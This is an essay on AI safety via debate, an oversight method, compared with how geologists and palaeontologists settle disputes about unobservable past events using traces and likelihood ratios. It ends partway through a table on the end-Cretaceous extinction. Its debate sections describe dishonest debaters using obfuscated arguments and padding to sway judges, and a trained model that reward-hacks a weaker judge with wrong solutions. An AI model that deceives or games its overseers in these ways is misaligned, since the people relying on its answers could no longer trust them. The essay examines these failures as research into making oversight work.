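# Convergent Traces in the Historical Sciences as a Model for AI Debate about Unobservable Facts

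## Judging a claim that nobody can check directly

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. The judge often cannot check the disputed fact directly. Geologists and palaeontologists have a similar problem, because the events they study happened long ago and will not happen again. They have settled many arguments by asking which explanation best accounts for the traces those events left. If such evidence tends to favour the true account of an extinction, it may also favour the AI system that argues for the true answer, at least under some conditions.

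*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the judge's problem. Two AI systems debated who was guilty in each of four short mysteries with known solutions. Both systems had the full story, but the judge had not read any of it. One system accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the mystery had thought guilty. Each side set out some facts, made its accusation and answered the other, under instructions not to invent evidence. The judge then had to name the guilty party. The mystery's author had written down a definite answer, but the judge could not look it up.

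### What the judge can reach

In some disputes the judge can check the answer directly once the debaters have narrowed the question far enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced the method, gives the example of counting all the primes below a number so large that no judge could do the count. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states a false total. Her count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be false, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks out the false part, and so on. For a range of a billion numbers, about thirty of these steps reduce the dispute to whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test.

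In other disputes, the judge can't check the answer directly but can see fragments of evidence that bear on it. Irving and colleagues designed a game around a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which both debaters can see and the judge cannot. The debaters may say anything about the picture, and each may reveal one pixel, which neither can fake. A single pixel is not enough to identify the animal, but it can show that a debater has just said something false about the picture. The detective debates also belong in this group, but their weakness is that the judge received the facts in the debaters' own words and had to trust that both sides had obeyed the rule against invention. Most work on the distant past belongs here too. The phrase "Sherlock-Holmes situation", from *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science* (2015), describes this work well, because the causes are in the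 past, where no experiment can reach them, and the investigator has to infer them from whatever remains.

In other disputes, nothing the judge sees depends on the answer. Irving and colleagues mention a tossed coin that nobody ever reveals. Two debaters could argue for heads and tails at any length, and the judge would still be guessing. It is not always obvious beforehand whether a question is like the photograph or the coin, because it is easy to assume that evidence doesn't exist when nobody has thought to look for it.

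### How a debate runs

In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

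Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with an AI judge that voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to Alice, the debater that had proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob, the critic, received 0.25. Training then makes whatever earned the higher reward more likely. Once training has worked, the system can give its opening answer to a new question without holding a debate.

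In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many experimenters instead assign one correct and one incorrect answer to test whether the correct one wins. The debater with the correct answer, whether assigned or chosen, is called the honest debater, and the other is called the dishonest debater. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge without an opponent and may argue for a wrong answer.

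Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their photograph game shows why this might be true. Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, cannot admit there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another explanation, and each new one has to fit everything around it, while Alice only has to describe what is there. If Bob runs out of explanations for some pixel, Alice reveals it and wins.

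Irving and colleagues did not claim to have proved this for debates in general. They called it an empirical question to be settled for each setting, and much depends on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. An honest debater would help a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look. A judge who accepts any evidence for a favourite belief might end up further from the truth. They guessed, from intuition alone, that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

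### Where the proposal stands

Eight years later, debate is still a research proposal, with better theory than it had in 2018 and mixed experimental results. The main theoretical problem is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find in any practical amount of computing time. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two different primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The debater splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each that no prime factor lies in a certain range below the number's square root. Exactly one of these is false, and the opponent cannot tell which.

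*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) responded with a protocol in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the smaller claims and does not have to identify the false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems, using a rule against brittle arguments. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice reports that 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 can meet that standard, so she is wrong about at least 17, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she reports only 50, a single bad paper could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check them all. Under the new rule,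 Bob wins by showing that her argument is this sensitive.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, noted that debate had improved accuracy in experiments where the debaters had more information than the judge, but that the gains had not carried over to settings with little or no information gap. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested code and logic problems where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections, whereas the judges in the other two pairings tended only to summarise them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

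The training study by Kenton and colleagues is probably the most encouraging recent result. Without a critic, their model learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy by about two percentage points. But the critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

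Results with human judges are also divided. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Consultancy produced no improvement, and weaker AI judges mostly gained little from debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in the detective debates with devices such as padding and needless jargon, which either side could use, whether it accused the culprit or the innocent suspect. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary padding. The result is still relevant to an assumption that Buhl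 and colleagues listed as necessary, that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet build a strong case for an AI system's safety on debate.

### Traces, and how much each one counts

Much of the vocabulary for the historical side of the comparison comes from the philosopher Carol Cleland. *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences* (Cleland, 2012) describes historical research as having two stages. Researchers first propose several rival explanations for a puzzling set of traces, then search for a smoking gun to decide among them. A trace is a present-day effect from which one can infer something about the past event that caused it. A smoking gun is a trace that, taken with the rest of the evidence, shows that one of the proposed explanations is better than the others. This is weaker than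 the everyday meaning, because a trace may decisively favour one hypothesis over another and still leave open a third that nobody has proposed. Cleland thinks smoking guns usually exist, because most events leave a great many effects.

Convergence, also called consilience, means that several separate lines of evidence support the same hypothesis. For example, a thick bed of ash and a large crater are both evidence of a past volcanic eruption.

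To say how strongly a trace favours one hypothesis over another, one can use its likelihood ratio: how probable the trace is if the first hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis A after seeing evidence E as P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E). The rule for a rival B has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

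P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a judge knows that either the gardener or the lodger stole a watch and thinks the two equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. There is mud on the study carpet. The judge puts the chance of finding mud there at 50% if the gardener is the thief and 10% if the lodger is, which multiplies the odds by 5, to 5 to 1 that the gardener did it. The watch case then turns up in the potting shed, with a chance of 40% if the gardener is the thief and 10% if the lodger is. This multiplies the odds by 4, to 20 to 1, so the probability that the gardener is guilty is now 20/21, or about 95%. The mud alone would have brought it to 83%, and the watch case alone to 80%.

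The judge can multiply the ratios only if the traces are conditionally independent, meaning that once the judge assumes a particular thief, learning about the mud does not change the probability of finding the watch case in the shed. Connected traces, or traces that somebody has selected or planted, need more careful treatment. The result also depends on the starting odds: if the judge had begun at 20 to 1 against the gardener, the same two traces would only have brought the odds to even. A trace that is equally probable on both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however vivid it is. In the case of the hidden coin, every observation the judge can make has a ratio of 1.

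### What the comparison tests

In these terms, the hope behind AI debate is that when a fact can't be checked directly, the honest debater should be able to find traces that are much more probable if the correct answer is true, and the dishonest debater should struggle to explain them away, as Bob struggled with the cat's eye. We can look for this pattern in the history of geology and palaeontology, including in cases where it failed for a time.

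In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to need to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, since this keeps debates short. But arguments about the distant past very often combine several traces, and such a case can survive the loss of one. If the gardener's defender shows that the mud was there the day before, the odds fall from 20 to 1 down to 4 to 1, and the gardener is still the likelier thief. Irving and colleagues saw the problem with arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it, and they said that experiments would have to show whether this works.

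The analogy between historical science and AI debate is loose in places. Irving and colleagues compared debate to a courtroom, and Liu and colleagues borrowed their format from competitive debating. Unlike the participants in either, historical scientists can spend decades on a question and go back into the field for more evidence, and nobody assigns half of them to defend the wrong answer. They also can't look up the answer, so they succeed when one hypothesis outlasts its rivals, whereas an experimenter using a detective story knows the solution and can count correct verdicts. If the analogy holds despite these differences, honest debaters should do best on questions where the fact has left many traces that the judge can verify, and no better than chance where it has left none. The analogy would be doubtful if dishonest debaters, free to choose which traces to mention, could make an equally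 convincing case even where the evidence is plentiful.

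## The broken window and the argument that events leave more traces than needed

Cleland believes that most past events leave a smoking gun somewhere, and she illustrates her argument for this with a broken window. A baseball has gone through the glass. The ball is on the bedroom floor, pieces of glass lie on both sides of the empty frame, and anyone who walks in can explain the scene by a single event. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, Cleland (2002) asks the reader to imagine the same scene running backwards. Dozens of pieces of glass fly into the air. The ball leaves the floor and passes out through the frame just ahead of them, and then all the pieces arrive at the same moment, each in the one gap that fits its shape. Nothing in the room explains why so many separate objects move together, and nobody has ever seen it happen.

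The same difference makes it hard to commit a perfect crime. A burglar can prevent the crime by staying at home, but erasing it afterwards is much harder. The burglar leaves footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and light from the scene travels out into space. Each trace has to be removed separately, even each footprint, because removing one leaves the others intact.

### Lewis's asymmetry of overdetermination

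Cleland took this idea from the philosopher David Lewis (1979), who wanted to explain why we think the future depends on what happens now but the past does not. Lewis imagined that President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, but the signal had died in the wire. The world would then look much as it does today, except that there would be a fingerprint on the button, less gin in Nixon's bottle, a click on a tape recording and slight warmth in the wire. To make the world exactly as if he had never touched the button, one would have to undo each of these effects separately and by different means, because cooling the wire does not erase the click from the tape.

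Lewis explained the difficulty using the concept of a determinant, which he defined as "a minimal set of conditions jointly sufficient, given the laws of nature," for some fact. Together the conditions guarantee the fact, but if any one of them is removed, the rest do not. A fact is overdetermined at a given time if it has two or more essentially different determinants at that time. Overdetermination comes in degrees, since a fact may have two determinants or many.

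Let L stand for the laws of nature, E for an event, and T₁, T₂, … Tₙ for sets of later conditions with no members in common. If each set, combined with L, entails E, then E has n separate determinants at the later time. Destroying everything in T₁ still leaves the other n − 1.

Lewis thought that earlier events seldom overdetermine later ones. In the stock example, two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same instant, and even then his death has only two determinants. But later facts might overdetermine earlier ones on an enormous scale, a difference called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An illustration that goes back to Karl Popper is a stone dropped into a still pool. Any short stretch of the ripples is enough to work out where the stone went in, and there are countless such stretches. Ripples that closed in on a point from the edges of the pool would break no law of nature, but they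 don't occur.

Cleland illustrates the other direction with a house that burns down after a short circuit. The fire would not have happened without the short circuit, but it also required something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. An investigator who knew only about the short circuit could not have predicted the fire, but one who arrives afterwards can easily tell that there was a fire. Similarly, volcanologists can infer from a small part of the debris that there was a huge eruption at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, but they have much more trouble forecasting the next eruption of Vesuvius.

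Lewis presented the asymmetry as a plausible suggestion about how our world happens to be, and he thought it might fail in remote parts of space and time. A world containing a single atom would not have it. He also admitted that he did not know how to connect it with entropy, the measure of disorder that tends to increase with time. And he granted that most traces are too small, too scattered or too complicated for any human detective to read. This did not matter for his purposes, which required only that the traces exist, but it matters a good deal for Cleland's.

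### Why experiments are not automatically better

Cleland was answering critics such as Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who had written that hypotheses about the distant past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific." She argued that experimenters have a difficulty of their own, which comes from the other half of the asymmetry.

An experimenter usually tests a general claim, for example that copper expands when heated, by creating a condition and watching what follows. But the condition, like the short circuit, is only part of the cause. A faulty gauge may hide the expansion, or something other than the heat may produce it. Experimenters therefore repeat the test while changing the other circumstances one after another, and then remove the heat to see whether the effect goes away.

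The two Viking spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976 show what happens when experimenters can't run further controls. One of the experiments on board added a radioactively labelled nutrient to Martian soil. The soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes would. Heating the soil to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, as would be expected if the heat had killed something. But when the soil received more nutrient several days later, it gave off no new burst of gas, and some of the gas from the first reaction began to disappear. Nobody had anticipated this, and the landers couldn't run the extra controls that might have explained it. When Cleland wrote about the case in 2002, most scientists attributed the results to a chemical in the soil, while two of the original investigators still believed that they had found life.

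Historical scientists can never repeat the event with one condition changed, but if Lewis is right, they have a large supply of effects that already exist. Cleland thinks this is why they focus on proposing rival explanations and looking for a trace that distinguishes between them. In 2002 she concluded that neither historical nor experimental science is more rational than the other, because each uses the kind of evidence available to it. In *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013), she went further and argued that historical scientists have an advantage over experimenters, because the present contains records of the past but not of the future.

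### Common causes

Each rival explanation usually posits a single past event that accounts for several puzzling traces at once. Cleland justifies this preference for a single cause with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause. According to the principle, when things occur together that would be unlikely to do so by chance, the best explanation is usually a shared cause.

Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has left a baseball on the bedroom floor, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the window has broken for some unrelated reason. If these are independent, the chance of finding both by coincidence is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a baseball comes through the window on one day in 10,000, and that it always leaves both a ball on the floor and a broken window. This is ten times as likely as the coincidence. But if a child leaves a baseball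 on that floor every day, the chance of the coincidence rises to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the chance of a ball through the window. The principle therefore applies only where the association is improbable to begin with, and judging that takes background knowledge.

The principle is also statistical. It would be a poor guide in a world where most causes had only one effect, or where most events had no cause. Cleland thinks it works in ours because of the asymmetry of overdetermination. A typical event affects its surroundings in many ways, so the causal paths from it spread out towards the future. If several odd traces share a cause, that cause has probably left other traces too, so it makes sense to look for them. She accepts that some puzzling associations have separate causes. She cites the palaeontologist Douglas Erwin, who advises preferring a single cause unless there is evidence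 hard to reconcile with one.

The history of continental drift shows both the appeal of a common cause and how long it can take to establish one. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved apart. This explained why the coasts of Africa and South America match in shape, and why similar rock formations and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. The rival theory, that the Earth's crust moves only up and down as the interior cools and shrinks, left more of these facts unconnected. But nobody knew of anything that could push a continent sideways.

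In 1960 Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, proposed that the sea floor was spreading. Researchers then found that bands of rock on either side of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge alternate in magnetic direction, and that the pattern on one side mirrors the other. This is what one would expect if new crust forms at the ridge and moves away in both directions, recording each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. Cleland counts the bands as the smoking gun for sea-floor spreading. Even so, most geologists did not accept it until the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism a few years later. For about half a century, Wegener's hypothesis had explained more of the known traces than its rival but had not persuaded most experts.

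### The shards under the refrigerator

In 2005 the philosopher Derek Turner replied to Cleland by continuing the story of the window. Somebody sweeps up the glass and has the window repaired. A detective later finds a few shards under the refrigerator but cannot tell whether they came from a window or a wine glass. There may be other traces, such as the light that left the room when the ball came in, but nobody can use them to find out what happened.

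Turner argues that Lewis's asymmetry concerns which traces exist, while Cleland's conclusion concerns which traces scientists can find and interpret. Cleland had repeated Lewis's concession that some traces may be impossible for any human to decode. Yet her 2002 paper ends by claiming that overdetermination makes the probability of finding a discriminating trace "fairly high." That follows only if a reasonable share of the traces stay readable. The shards under the refrigerator are effects of the baseball, but if they are just as likely to be there after someone drops a wine glass, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1.

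Turner was building on the work of the philosopher Elliott Sober, who in 1988 described how some processes destroy information about the past. In Sober's example, a ball released from the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth and then stops at the bottom, wherever on the rim it started. Someone who finds it there can't work out the starting point, even by measuring the ball's position more carefully. Lewis could reply that the rolling ball warmed the bowl slightly, in a pattern that depended on its path, so the information is still somewhere in the motions of the molecules. This may be true, but nobody could recover it. The loss is awkward for Cleland's argument because she partly attributes the asymmetry of overdetermination to the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered, and the same tendency cools the wire, scatters the dust and brings the ball to rest.

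Enough of this kind of loss leads to what Turner calls local underdetermination. Two hypotheses can't both be true, the evidence available today supports them equally well, and what scientists know about the processes involved gives them reason to think the tie will probably never break. The last condition separates these cases from ordinary unsolved problems, where researchers have no particular reason for pessimism. The problem is "local" because it affects particular questions about the past, and Turner was not arguing that evidence can never decide between theories.

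According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2007 book *Making Prehistory*, Turner thinks the past is harder to study than the present in two ways. Nobody can intervene in it, and our theories about the past imply that much of the evidence is gone for good. Theories about things too small to see have no such implication. A physicist who can't yet detect a particle may hope for a better instrument, but no instrument will help a palaeontologist if the relevant tissue rotted away before the bone turned to stone.

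Cleland replied in 2013 that information that is out of reach now may not be lost. Evidence that life on Earth goes back at least 3.8 billion years comes from tiny grains of rock with an unexpectedly high proportion of the lighter form of carbon, which living things take up more readily. Before laboratories could analyse such small samples, a geologist might reasonably have said that no evidence of such early life survived. Cleland could also point out that dinosaur colour, Turner's own example of something palaeontologists would never discover, had turned out to be partly discoverable. Turner argues in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* that this matters less to the dispute than it might seem.

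Cleland's reply is a good reason to be careful about declaring any question closed, but it doesn't show that most questions are open. She writes that one can never rule out finding a smoking gun, but the chance could still be tiny. She also concedes that without suitable methods scientists may have to resign themselves to several equally viable hypotheses, which is close to what Turner had said.

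The disagreement affects how much weight to give missing evidence. In 1996 a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center proposed that microbes had produced several strange features of ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. Its tiny crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral, attracted the most attention. About a quarter of them were six-sided in cross-section and almost free of impurities. Some bacteria on Earth make crystals just like these, and in 2002 there was no known way for them to form without life. The team called them a smoking gun. Most scientists were unconvinced, and Cleland thought this was partly because no one had found a second trace that was equally hard to explain without microbes. She argued that if the microbes had existed, overdetermination would lead one to expect such traces, but years of work with sophisticated equipment had not found any.

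How much this absence counts depends on how likely a second trace was to survive and be recognised. Suppose researchers had an 80% chance of finding one if there had been microbes, and a 5% chance of finding something that looked like one if there had not. The probability of finding nothing is then 20% with microbes and 95% without, so finding nothing cuts the odds in favour of microbes to about a fifth of what they were. But if most such traces would have perished, and the chance of finding one was only 10% even with microbes, the probabilities are 90% and 95%, and finding nothing hardly changes the odds. On Turner's view of how quickly traces disappear, many questions about the past will be more like the second case.

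### An egg with a false history

Lewis's version of the asymmetry has another problem, unrelated to anyone's ability to read traces. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrates it with an example in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Egg is stuck to the pan, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has recorded the event on video. If Lewis is right, these traces should be enough to establish the event several times over.

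Elga assumes, as Lewis did, that the laws of nature are deterministic, so the exact state of the world at 8:05 fixes the past as well as the future. If we run the laws backwards from that state, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into the open shell. This requires extraordinarily precise coordination among a vast number of molecules.

Suppose we move a few of the molecules in the pan very slightly at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again. The displaced molecules hit their neighbours at the wrong angles, those neighbours hit others, and the disturbance spreads until the converging waves no longer form. The egg stays in the pan. In this past, Gretta never cracked an egg into the pan, yet the cooked egg, the memory and the video are all present at 8:05. Elga argues that the same thing happens with many ordinary irreversible processes, including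 shattering glass.

The altered past obeys the laws of nature and leads to every trace a person could notice, so those traces are not sufficient for the cracking of the egg in Lewis's sense. A real determinant would have to include some exact facts about the few molecules we moved, which leaves little room for the huge number of separate determinants Lewis had in mind.

In the altered past, Gretta's memory and the neighbour's video came about through an extremely unlikely combination of molecular motions. The laws allow this past, but we reject it because it is improbable given what we assume about the condition of the world at earlier times. In terms of likelihood ratios, Lewis needed traces that would be impossible if the event had not happened, which would make the ratio infinite, whereas Cleland needs only a large ratio. She already allowed in 2002 that collections of traces might give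 strong but inconclusive support, although she left open whether the probabilities depend on background conditions. Elga's example is a reason to think that they do. The objection therefore damages Lewis's account much more than Cleland's, and a working geologist could probably ignore it, though Turner's objection is harder for a geologist to ignore.

### What happens to traces afterwards

Whether there is enough evidence to identify a past event depends on what has happened to its traces since. The baseball created information when it scattered glass around the room, and later processes may preserve, modify or destroy that information. Hot sun can bake footprints into mud, and a flood can then bury them under sediment that protects them for millions of years. Dry air preserves wooden tools, and darkness preserves pigments.

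Modified traces are still useful if scientists understand the modification. Archaeologists know that larger objects tend to move upwards through the ground, so they can allow for this when interpreting an object's depth. Radiocarbon dating depends on a change that follows a precise rule. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after they die the amount falls by half about every 5,730 years. Wood that has a quarter of its original carbon-14 has been through two of these periods, so it is about 11,500 years old. After ten periods less than a thousandth is left, which makes dating very difficult, and eventually the decay removes the evidence altogether.

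These processes all happen at once, and there is no general reason to expect preservation to outpace loss. How often enough evidence survives is an empirical question, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure it, because there is no limit to how many questions one can ask about the past or how detailed they can be. A photograph of the empty frame and the ball might show how the window broke without showing who threw the ball. *Stepping forwards by looking back* (Currie, 2021) describes a debate that has focused on how common the loss of information is over geological time and how far scientists can make up for it.

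### What is left of Cleland's argument

Turner has never denied that the method works in many cases. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, gives the example of a basalt ridge in Connecticut, about 25 to 30 metres wide and many miles long, that formed from magma around 200 million years ago. Geologists wanted to know whether the magma had risen straight up through cracks in the crust or had flowed in sideways, perhaps from a volcano. Two of them, Philpotts and Asher, sampled different parts of the ridge and looked at how crystals in the rock had rotated and at small ramp-like structures near its edges. These showed that the magma had spread outwards from a central, finger-shaped plume and that some of it had then flowed back. Turner counts this as a smoking gun for a modified version of the sideways-flow hypothesis. The evidence discriminated between the two original hypotheses and led the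 geologists to revise the one it favoured.

Other research fits Cleland's description less well. Animals in the fossil record just after a mass extinction tend to be smaller than those just before it, a pattern palaeontologists call the Lilliput effect. No single fossil could establish this, because the pattern appears only across a large number of specimens. Historical scientists also rely on models. One group used a climate simulation to show that even if ice had once covered almost the whole Earth, a belt of open water could have remained near the equator, where life might have survived. The simulation made that history more credible without anyone finding a new trace of it. Turner does not regard these as counterexamples, since Cleland never claimed that every historical scientist searches for a smoking gun.

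Her answer to Gee works without Lewis's stronger claims, since a test needs only traces with a large likelihood ratio. Hiding an event completely is also usually much harder than preventing it. But she has not shown that a discriminating trace will probably turn up for any given question. To expect one, a scientist needs to know something about the particular event, such as what it would have left behind and what has happened to the site since.

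In an AI debate, the debater who finds a trace and the judge who assesses it may differ greatly in what they can recognise, a problem Turner's detective does not face. An honest debater might tell window glass from wine glass at once, but if the judge can't, the debater's word gives the judge little evidence, since the opponent can say the reverse. The shards become evidence for the judge only if the debater can point to something the judge can check, such as whether the pieces are flat or curved.

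## The end-Cretaceous extinction and how one explanation won

About 66 million years ago, a large share of species on Earth died out. *Historical Reconstruction* (Forber and Griffith, 2011) gives an estimate of 60–80%. The extinct groups included the flying reptiles, the ammonites (shelled relatives of the squid) and all dinosaurs except the birds. Many fossils common up to a certain level in the rock are missing above it, and in some places a thin bed of clay marks the change. This level is the boundary between the Cretaceous period and the Paleogene, which older work calls the Tertiary.

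The leading explanation for the end-Cretaceous extinction is that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across struck what is now Mexico. Before 1980 an impact was one suggestion among many, and many palaeontologists suspected nobody would ever know the cause.

### The explanations before 1980

The other suggestions included disease, a changing climate, volcanic eruptions, a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, a nearby exploding star, and fresh water from an Arctic lake spreading over the surface of the oceans. Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, noted that two recent meetings had produced no sign of a consensus. They thought a major obstacle was that almost all the evidence came from fossils. Fossils showed which organisms had disappeared, but several of the proposed causes could have killed the same organisms.

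Alvarez and colleagues recalled in a later talk that the editor who accepted their paper had already published several others on the cause of the extinction. He told them that if there were n such papers, at least n minus one had to be wrong. His reasoning assumes that the extinction had a single cause, which some palaeontologists still dispute.

### A layer of iridium

The physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and their colleagues Frank Asaro and Helen Michel wanted to know how long the boundary clay near Gubbio, in Italy, had taken to form. They were not looking for an asteroid. Their method for dating the clay, which is only about a centimetre thick, relied on iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust, probably because most of it sank into the core. Meteorite dust contains much more iridium and settles on the Earth all the time. If the dust falls at a steady rate,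 a bed with more iridium must have taken longer to build up.

The iridium level rose from about 0.3 parts per billion below the boundary to 9.1 parts per billion in the clay. None of the 27 other elements measured showed a similar rise. At a steady rate of dustfall, the clay would have taken more than a million years to form, which is longer than the dates of the surrounding rock allow.

The team then tested less dramatic explanations. Two clay beds from just below the boundary contained no detectable excess of iridium, which counted against the idea that clay simply collects it. The excess was not peculiar to Italy, because iridium also rose at the boundary in Denmark, by a factor of about 160, and in New Zealand, by a factor of about 20. Seawater seemed to contain too little iridium to be the source. The team calculated from measurements off California that a column of water 100 metres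 deep would hold at most 4 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre. A centimetre of the Danish clay held about 72 billionths, nearly twenty times as much.

An exploding star could also have scattered iridium over the planet, but it should have left plutonium-244 too, and the team found none. The ratio of the two forms of iridium in the clay also matched the solar system's to within 1%. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that an asteroid or comet had struck the Earth and thrown dust into the stratosphere. The dust would have blocked sunlight for several years, stopped photosynthesis and starved the animals that depended on plants or plankton. Small animals that ate insects or decaying vegetation might have survived, and plants could have grown back from seeds and roots.

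Within two years geologists had reported the iridium layer at nearly forty sites worldwide. This weakened most of the older hypotheses, although the iridium did not contradict all of them. For example, an epidemic could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before an asteroid arrived. Cleland argues that nobody had shown the epidemic hypothesis to be false, and that palaeontologists stopped taking it seriously because they had a better explanation of the whole body of evidence.

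If disease caused the extinction, the impact was a coincidence. Suppose that an asteroid of this size strikes once in 100 million years, and that the fossils place the extinction within 100,000 years before or after the impact. The chance of an unrelated impact falling in that window is about 1 in 500. The iridium is therefore evidence against the disease hypothesis after all, if the dates are accurate enough.

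### The volcanic reply and the shocked quartz

Volcanologists had a more serious alternative. Eruptions can bring up material from deep in the Earth, where there is more iridium than at the surface. The Deccan Traps, an enormous region of lava flows in west-central India, are about the right age. On the evidence available in the early 1980s, either an impact or huge eruptions might have produced the iridium layer.

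The next important trace was damaged quartz. Bohor, Foord and colleagues (1984), in *Mineralogic evidence for an impact event at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary*, described grains crossed by sets of parallel planes at angles set by the crystal's structure. Quartz like this forms only at pressures more than 80,000 times that of the atmosphere. At the time, geologists knew of it only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions.

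Critics could still explain the quartz in other ways. The first grains came from Montana, and erosion might have washed them out of an older crater nearby. That explanation became much harder to believe when geologists found the same kind of quartz at the boundary in Europe, the north Pacific and New Zealand.

Volcanoes might also have been able to shock quartz after all. In 1986 one group reported similar planes in quartz from the Toba eruption in Sumatra, but only about 1% of the grains had them, and each of those grains had a single set. At the boundary about a quarter of the grains had planes, usually in several intersecting sets. In 1988 Alexopoulos and colleagues compared quartz from several geological settings, and Cleland credits them with establishing that eruptions do not produce the kind found at the boundary. Seitz and Bohor (1988), in *Shocked quartz grains at the Cretaceous-Tertiary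 boundary*, also rejected a volcanic origin. By this time most geologists accepted that a large body had hit the Earth.

### The crater

They accepted it without a crater. There had been several false alarms. One candidate was a 35-kilometre-wide structure at Manson, Iowa, whose rocks resembled some of the boundary grains. In 1991 Hildebrand and colleagues identified a much larger crater beneath the Yucatán peninsula, near the village of Chicxulub. Measurements of small variations in gravity give it a diameter of 175–180 kilometres.

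The following year another team dated the crater to 64.98 million years ago, give or take 0.05 million, and glassy beads from the boundary layer to 65.01 million, give or take 0.08 million. Geologists have since moved the date of the extinction from 65 to 66 million years ago, as Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025) notes. The two dates still match because the team used the same method for both, so a calibration error would have shifted them together. Isotopes in the crater's melted rock also matched those in the beads.

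Cleland thinks that failure to find a crater would have counted little against the impact hypothesis, because most of the Earth is ocean and the movement of the sea floor may have destroyed a crater there. The figures in Forber and Griffith suggest that it would have counted for more. Nearly two-thirds of the Earth's surface was oceanic crust at the time of the extinction, and almost a quarter of that crust has since sunk into the interior. If the asteroid struck at random, there was therefore only about a one in six chance that its crater would be destroyed in this way. In the 1980s the missing crater was weak evidence against an impact mainly because geologists had not searched thoroughly for buried ones. If a complete survey had found no crater, that would have been a real problem for the hypothesis.

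The table compares the main traces against the rival explanations. A tie means the trace gives little reason to prefer one listed explanation over another.

| Trace | Impact | Deccan eruptions | Exploding star | Slow climate change or disease | What it leaves tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium in the boundary clay | Expected | Possible, if it came from deep in the Earth | Possible | Unexplained | Impact, eruptions, star |
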